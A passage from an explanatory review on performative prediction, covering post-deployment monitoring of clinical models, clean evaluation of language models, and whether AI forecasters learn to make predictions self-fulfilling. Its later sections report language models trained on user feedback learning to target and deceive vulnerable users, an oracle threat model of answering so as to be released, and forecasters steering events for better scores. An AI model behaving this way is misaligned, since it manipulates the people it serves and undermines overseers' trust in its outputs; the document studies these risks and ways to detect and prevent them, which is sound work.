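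In simulations where the model had become less accurate, a monitor that did not account for doctors' responses was sometimes the fastest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Of the six corrected methods, those checking for extreme predictions were consistently the best at detecting problems, and they need no inverse weights. Randomising follow-up sped up detection when the change affected patients who got an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those who didn't, because randomising left fewer patients without one. For this model, the researchers think checking for extreme predictions in ordinary records is a reasonable choice, although an alarm is harder to interpret and may only mean that the model was never well calibrated for some small group.

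Few developers seem to plan for any of this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA, the American regulator, had a plan for monitoring after deployment. Even a good plan may cover only accuracy, a criticism that van Amsterdam and colleagues make of guidance from both the FDA and its European counterpart.

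### Trials of the model's use

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether using a model helps by giving access to randomly chosen doctors or nurses and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. Both groups treat patients as they think best, so the trial measures the effect of everything clinicians do with the predictions, including ignoring them.

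A model's accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect on care. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in a Thai hospital. The model was very accurate, with an AUC of 0.93. The alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but cut the median wait only from 50 minutes to 46. In another trial, with 598 emergency patients, a sepsis warning combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait from 3 hours to 2.3. Those patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days instead of 22.5). But the trial tested the warning and the message together, so these improvements can't be attributed to the warning alone.

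Studies without random assignment can be misleading even when they resemble randomized trials. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,906 hospital patients who triggered an alert, comparing the 1,409 whom doctors reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group (about 15 patients) and 2.07% of the second (about 31). The analysis adjusted for differences between the groups, but doctors may have had unrecorded reasons for not responding to some alerts. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond might also have been counted in the second group, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

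A randomised trial would avoid both problems. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) have published the plan for one, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, but no results yet. Some of the researchers work for VUNO, a company in Seoul. In their "stepped-wedge" trial, every group of patients starts without the system and switches to it at a different, randomly chosen time. This makes it easier to recruit hospitals that want the system, but the analysis has to separate the system's effect from other changes over the same months.

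Chislett and colleagues point out that a holdback group can also serve as a trial, because the hospital can compare the group's outcomes with everyone else's. But a group that is big enough for retraining may be too small for a trial. In the pre-eclampsia example, using the score lowers a woman's risk by roughly 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, but the comparison would have a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, so the hospital could easily miss a real benefit.

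A successful trial also doesn't show that a model's predictions are accurate. An alarm that greatly exaggerates every risk could still save lives by making nurses check on patients more often. The result applies to the version the hospital tested and the staff who used it, so a major update may need another trial.

### Clean tests for language models

These methods are hard to apply to language models. Nobody can withhold chatbots from a random part of the internet, and testers seldom know the probability that the writer of a given essay used one. Testers can instead look for material that chatbots haven't affected.

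One way to keep a test clean is to build it from text written before ChatGPT's release. An archive from 2019 contains almost no chatbot prose, and its writers hadn't picked up words from chatbots. But it contains no recent events, software or slang, so a good score on it may be weak evidence of how well a model handles today's questions. Hospital records from before a model's launch have the same weakness, because treatments and patients change.

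A second problem with old archives is that models may have trained on them. In the earlier example of two language models, R predicted human prose better than M, with an average penalty of 2.9 against 3.0. M looked better on fresh text because it had written some of it. Suppose a tester switches to an old archive, but M has memorised a tenth of it and R has memorised none. If M's penalty on the memorised passages is only 0.5, its average falls to 2.75, and M again scores better than R. Memorising just over 4% of the archive would be enough to put M ahead.

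Archives that have never been online, such as a company's old letters or an exam board's scripts, are safer sources of test text. But they are less varied, and a tester who sends them to a developer's servers can't be sure they will stay out of later training data. Researchers can instead train a new model only on text from before a certain date and test it on later text that still predates chatbots. This avoids both problems but doesn't test the models people are using.

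To protect reference answers, testers can have people label examples in a supervised room, on computers with no access to AI. In the earlier example, annotators who copied 40% of their labels from M made M look nine points better than R, although R was actually five points better. Supervised labels would put R ahead again. But supervision is expensive, and small tests are imprecise. If the two models' errors are independent, a tester needs about 900 supervised labels for an 80% chance of reliably detecting a five-point difference.

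Supervision stops people from copying, but it doesn't undo what they have already learned from chatbots. An annotator who has read chatbot prose every day for two years may have come to prefer it. The people willing to work without AI may also be unusual, as METR found with programmers. And if experts normally use AI to check their work, their unaided answers may contain more mistakes. Supervised labels are good for measuring what people can do alone, but they aren't always the best source of correct answers.

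Some tasks have answers that deploying a model can't change. One is proving mathematical theorems, where a program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Whether a proof is valid doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Forecasting earthquakes or next week's rain is similar, because neither responds to the forecast.

Deployment can change which questions are in a test even when a proof checker does the grading. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 open problems and mathematicians publish the proofs. If the next test uses the 40 problems that are still open, the same model may score close to zero even though it hasn't got worse. Published proofs can also enter later models' training data. The checker confirms only that a proof fits the formal statement of a problem, so someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what the mathematician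 meant.

The larger loss is relevance, because most people ask chatbots for things like advice, explanations and help with writing, which have no answer that a program can check. Skill at forecasting rain is also weak evidence of skill at forecasting bank failures, where part of the difficulty is predicting how depositors will react to the forecast.

Each kind of test has a different weakness, so testers can learn from comparing results across several. If R beats M on supervised labels and on a private archive, but loses on labels from unsupervised annotators, a likely explanation is that those annotators copied M's output.

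### Can developers optimise their way out?

A developer could instead accept that a model changes its data and look for one that does well anyway. Retraining may lead to a stable model, and a wider search may lead to a performatively optimal one. Both methods aim at accuracy in present use, and neither accounts for whether people are better off.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. To fill in the details, suppose that doctors increase the dose in proportion to the predicted risk, reaching a full dose at 60%, and that the benefit is proportional to the dose. These are the results of three possible predictions:

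| Predicted risk | Share of full dose | Patient's actual risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, the untreated risk | 83% | 17% | 0.250 |
| 30%, the stable prediction | 50% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 36%, the optimal prediction | 60% | 26% | 0.202 |

The prediction that helps the patient most has the worst score. The stable prediction is perfectly calibrated but leaves the patient with nearly twice the risk. The optimal prediction has the best score but is also worse for the patient than the most helpful one. If the treatment had serious side effects, a lower dose might be the right choice, but neither method would lower it for that reason.

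Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce a deployed model's error. "Learning" means fitting the current data better, and "steering" means moving the data to where errors are smaller. The score can be the same whether steering helps or harms people. In the earlier example of bank failures, announcing a 0% risk and announcing a 100% risk gave the same Brier score, although 19 times as many banks failed after the 100% announcement.

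Developers could instead choose a model for its effects on people. According to Fybish and Susnjak, the philosopher Khosrowi sees problems with both this approach and trying to cancel out a model's influence. Choosing predictions for their good effects can make them less credible, because users can no longer take them as honest estimates. Cancelling out the influence can lose real benefits.

A model could avoid this dilemma by giving two predictions, which the "prediction-under-intervention" models recommended by van Amsterdam and colleagues would allow. The doctor in the example would see a risk of 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Both figures could stay accurate whatever the doctor decided, and the doctor and patient could weigh the side effects themselves. But if doctors then treated every such patient, the hospital would have no new records of untreated patients to check the 50%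 against.

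## Would a system rewarded for accuracy learn to make its predictions come true?

A developer who searches for the performatively optimal model chooses it partly for its effect on the world. A forecasting system might learn to choose its forecasts the same way, without anyone intending it, if its training rewards accuracy and its forecasts affect what happens.

Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that a company will go bankrupt within a year. If the forecast is below 0.5, lenders keep lending and the chance of bankruptcy is 0.3. If it is 0.5 or more, they stop lending and the chance is 0.95. The system could honestly publish either 0.3 or 0.95, because each would match the chance of bankruptcy once people had read it. The expected Brier scores of these forecasts are 0.21 and 0.0475, and lower is better. A system that picks the forecast with the best expected score will therefore publish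 0.95, which raises the company's chance of bankruptcy from 0.3 to 0.95.

To see why, it helps to split the score in two. If an event has probability R after a forecast of p, the expected Brier score is

(p − R)² + R(1 − R)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is and is zero for both honest forecasts. The second measures how hard the event is to predict and is largest when R is 0.5. Someone forecasting rain can reduce only the first part, but a forecaster who influences lenders can also reduce the second by making bankruptcy nearly certain or nearly impossible. If a low forecast had reassured lenders so much that the chance of bankruptcy dropped to 0.01, the same system would have announced 0.01 and saved the company.

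### Oracles and Predict-O-Matic

AI safety researchers came to this problem through a proposal to make powerful AI safer by letting it only answer questions. They call such a system an oracle. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that an oracle can still affect the world through its answers. They assume that the oracle is extremely capable, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release brings the highest possible reward. It follows that the oracle will give such an answer. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe under them should also be safe in easier cases.

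A forecast can cause the outcome it predicts even if the system that made it has no plan to escape. Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) imagines a machine built to make accurate predictions about anything, and its characters disagree about what the machine will do. The forum post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists several of their worries, including that the machine's forecasts will move share prices and votes, and that it will push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict.

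The story also describes an incentive to make the world less predictable, because someone who can cause an unlikely event can bet on it first. The post's real examples involve people. In one, an unknown pollster published a poll that showed the singer Kid Rock beating Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, a contract that paid $1 if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, then finished the day at 70. Anyone who knew the poll was fake could have bought the contract at the lower price. A political scientist who looked into the case thought the pollster mainly wanted to fool the press, so the case is better evidence that someone could profit this way than that the pollster meant to.

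Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, apply the argument to large language models, which they treat as predictors of text. In their example, a model's owners trade on its share price forecasts, so when it forecasts a fall, they sell and the price falls. The researchers argue that even a model that optimizes only its current answer would be more accurate if it forecast an outcome that the forecast itself makes very likely. They worry because highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones; dead people, for example, are easier to predict than living people.

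People might refuse to act on a forecast of disaster, but Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this is enough protection. It wouldn't protect against forecasts that look good to people who can't judge them properly. Even when everyone dislikes a forecast, each person may have a reason to help it come true. An investor who reads that the market will fall is better off selling, although investors as a group would be better off if nobody sold.

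### What does training reward?

Suppose developers train a model on bankruptcies from 2000 to 2020. Those outcomes are already recorded, so a forecast of 0.95 can't make a company fail. The model scores best by being accurate, and training gives it no direct reward for steering outcomes. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that training doesn't discourage steering either, because the model never had a chance to steer an outcome and score worse for it. What the model does once people read its forecasts depends on how it generalises.

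Training on outcomes that follow deployment is different, although it doesn't always reward steering. If R′ is how much the event's probability rises for each unit that the forecast rises, the slope of the expected Brier score is

2(p − R) + R′(1 − 2p)

Ordinary retraining treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, so it follows only the first term, which pulls the forecast towards the observed frequency. The second term is the reward for steering. In the earlier example of bank failures, the failure rate was 0.05 + 0.9p. At a forecast of 0.4, the first term is −0.02, so retraining raises the forecast slightly towards the stable value of 0.5. The second term is 0.18, which outweighs the first, so a system that followed the whole slope would lower its forecast towards 0.

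Retraining can still lead to a self-confirming forecast. As in the earlier example of panicking depositors, the forecast it settles on depends on the starting forecast, not on which forecast scores better.

Steering outcomes is an advantage when someone, or some part of the training process, compares the scores that different forecasts earned after people had read them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this could happen. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one it expects to score best. Developers might keep the models with the best records, or customers might buy from the most accurate company. Suppose ten firms forecast bankruptcies in ten separate countries, all using ordinary retraining, and five settle on a probability of 0.3 and five on 0.95. If customers keep only the firms with the best scores, the 0.95 firms will remain, and their forecasts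 help cause the bankruptcies they predict, even though no firm or model intended this.

### Which training methods learn to change the data?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes small tests of whether a learning program would change its own future data to improve its score. In one test, the program predicts two random numbers each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and therefore easy to predict. Doing this raises the current round's expected squared error by at least 0.25 but lowers the error in the next round.

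The other test is a game in which cooperating takes 0.5 points from the program's score now and adds 1 point in the next round. The researchers set the program to count only its current reward, so it should never cooperate.

| Training method | Did programs give up current performance to improve later rounds? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient training | Almost never |
| Population-based training, with large populations | Often |
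| Q-learning that counts only the current reward | In three of five runs |
| Population-based training with "context swapping" | Rarely, but up to 20% of the time in some small populations |

Population-based training runs many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Each program still learned only from its current round, but those that happened to make their own later rounds easier scored better, so the process copied them.

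Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, went wrong for another reason. A program that usually repeats its last action mostly learns from cases where it cooperates after cooperating or defects after defecting, so it can credit its current action with a reward that its previous action earned. Developers could therefore get this behaviour by accident, even from a method they had set up to ignore the future.

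Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing users a type of article increased their interest in it, and users who disliked the top articles came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers built both effects into the simulation, the result shows that a training method can strengthen such effects, but not how large they are on a real site.

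Context swapping moves each program to a different copy of the environment after every round, so if a program changes its copy in a way that would help it later, another program gets the benefit. The method worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports more recent evidence from language models trained to earn approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A tester who read 50 random conversations from such a system would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

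This experiment shows that language models can learn to influence the people whose reactions determine their score. It doesn't show that a forecaster would learn to steer events, because the models were rewarded for approval rather than accuracy.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a reward only for answers that nobody sees. Every so often, at random, a machine hides the oracle's answer, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Its reward is therefore

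I × S

where S is the answer's score and I is 1 if the machine hid the answer and 0 if it didn't. Steering doesn't pay, because an answer that can influence people never earns anything. The design is similar to a holdback group, except that the hidden cases supply the system's reward as well as clean data.

The researchers tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When they published a forecast, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned without one, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its published forecasts remained wrong. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, it predicted 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

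This kind of error can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants forecasts that prove wrong because people act to prevent the harm. The paper also suggests a variant in which the machine hides answers only in the imagined world that the oracle uses to choose its answer. People can then see every real answer, but there are no real cases of hidden answers to show whether the imagined world is accurate.

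A counterfactual oracle can answer only questions whose outcomes a machine can check. To check an answer about whether a treatment works, for example, doctors would have to give the treatment even when they couldn't see the oracle's answer. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first oracle's reward would then depend on how they reacted to the second one's answer.

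Hubinger and colleagues think other AI systems could cause the same problem even if nobody deliberately asked a second oracle. Hiding one bankruptcy forecast achieves little if lenders can read a nearly identical forecast from another model. They conclude that, to avoid this, a model would probably have to predict what would happen in a world without powerful AI, which may be very different from the world its users live in. They also consider training a model to ignore the consequences of its own forecasts, but they don't know whether ordinary training would produce such a model or how to make that more likely.

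Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of safe answers. This might prevent elaborate manipulation, but it wouldn't help with the bankruptcy forecast, where the system can do harm just by choosing between two numbers. The researchers warn against using this design for questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

### Can a better scoring rule remove the incentive?

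The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that an honest forecast has the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that no strictly proper rule guarantees honesty when forecasts do affect outcomes. For any such rule, in some cases a dishonest forecast scores better than the only honest one.

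They also calculate how dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be. Suppose the probability of a yes-or-no event moves by at most α for each unit that the forecast moves. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast p is wrong by at most

α × |p − 0.5|

Suppose the event's probability rises in a straight line with the forecast, with a slope α of 0.2, and the honest forecast is 70%. The best-scoring forecast is then about 77%, and issuing it makes the event happen about 71% of the time. Exaggerating makes the event slightly more predictable, and for small exaggerations this improves the score by more than the forecast's error lowers it.

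For yes-or-no events, other scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one, provided α has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy very unevenly. To keep errors within one percentage point when α can be as high as 1, the researchers' rule makes accuracy about 4,000 times as important near a forecast of two-thirds as near a half. A model trained this way might be much worse at forecasts near a half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also constructs rules that remove the incentive to manipulate, but only for yes-or-no events and particular kinds of response.

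None of this solves the bankruptcy example, where both forecasts are already honest but one scores better. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring a forecast by its estimated distance from the true probability. For the Brier score, this means keeping (p − R)² and dropping R(1 − R), so forecasts of 0.3 and 0.95 both score zero.

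Nobody can observe R directly, but two independent outcomes, y₁ and y₂, that follow the same forecast p are enough to estimate the distance between p and R. The average value of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is (p − R)². A bank with thousands of similar borrowers could use this method, but a forecaster of one company's bankruptcy sees only one outcome. The method also removes the reward for choosing 0.95 without giving any reason to choose 0.3 instead.

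### Conditional forecasts and competing forecasters

Another approach is to give a separate forecast for each way people might respond, like the paired predictions for doctors described earlier. In the bankruptcy example, the forecasts would be 95% if lenders withdraw and 30% if they don't. Boeken and colleagues prove that such forecasts have a single correct answer if they affect the outcome only through the responses they name.

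But a forecaster may benefit from lying to influence the response. Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which also works with Brier scores, where lower is better. Suppose a company wants to fund whichever of two projects is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance and project B has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster gets A funded and has an expected score of 0.25. A forecaster who claims A has only a 20% chance and forecasts B honestly gets B funded instead, and has an expected score of 0.1875. The lie about A doesn't hurt the forecaster's score, because the company never finds out how A would have done.

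Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and judge each by how much better it scores than the others. If both are honest, neither gains from B being chosen, because a project that is easier to predict improves both scores equally. Suppose one forecaster lies and says 20% for A, the other honestly says 50%, and the company believes the more favourable forecast for each project. The company funds A, and the liar does worse, with an expected score of 0.34 against the honest forecaster's 0.25. Hudson proves that under this rule, in any equilibrium (where no forecaster can do better by changing only its own forecasts), the company chooses the best project and gets honest forecasts about it. Among scoring rules that don't favour particular outcomes, no other kind achieves this, so developers are unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

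In a simulation with eight possible actions, Hudson's training directly rewarded models for influencing which action the user chose. Models scored in the ordinary way became very accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and users stopped getting better results. Competitive scoring prevented this and also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't. It also requires the options to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit for lunch but not what to order. A forecast that the professor won't enjoy the meal might lead the professor to order something cheap, which makes the forecast come true.

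### Do present systems do this?

None of these works reports a deployed forecasting system that chose its forecasts for their effect on events. Quintin Pope's essay *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* gives one reason to doubt that current models do this. Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, worries that a system trained to predict human preferences would look for ways to make them easier to predict. Pope replies that these systems make predictions without having a long-term goal of predicting well, just as people see without making good eyesight a long-term goal.

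This description is reasonable for a model trained only to predict existing text, but Williams and Carroll's experiment suggests it is less reassuring for models also trained on people's reactions.

A second reason is that most forecasts have little influence, and the reward for steering shrinks even faster than the influence. If α is 0.01 and the honest forecast is 70%, the best possible exaggeration improves the expected Brier score by only 0.000004. A developer comparing an honest model with an exaggerating one would need around 30 billion forecasts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Selection by track record could hardly favour the exaggerating model when its advantage is this small. In the bankruptcy example, about 20 forecasts from each would be enough. The argument therefore gives little reassurance about forecasts that many people act on, or about a system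 that can work out its influence without trial and error.

It would be hard to tell from accuracy alone whether a system had learned to make its predictions come true, because ordinary retraining can also produce self-confirming forecasts. Showing that the system changes its forecast when it learns that people will read it would not be enough either, because an honest forecaster who expects lenders to react should do the same.

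A better test would give the system many simulated situations, each with two honest forecasts. Bankruptcy would be the more predictable outcome in some situations, and survival in others. A system that chose the more predictable outcome in both kinds of situation would be behaving as if it were steering the outcome.

Testers could also look for exaggeration in situations with only one honest forecast. Under the Brier score, steering should push forecasts away from 50%, and more strongly when the system has more influence. Ordinary overconfidence can look similar, so testers would need to compare these forecasts with the system's forecasts of things it can't affect, such as rain. To check whether training caused the exaggeration, they could train one copy of the system on outcomes that followed published forecasts and another on outcomes that followed hidden ones. If only the first copy learned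 to exaggerate when it had influence, the reward for steering would probably be the cause.
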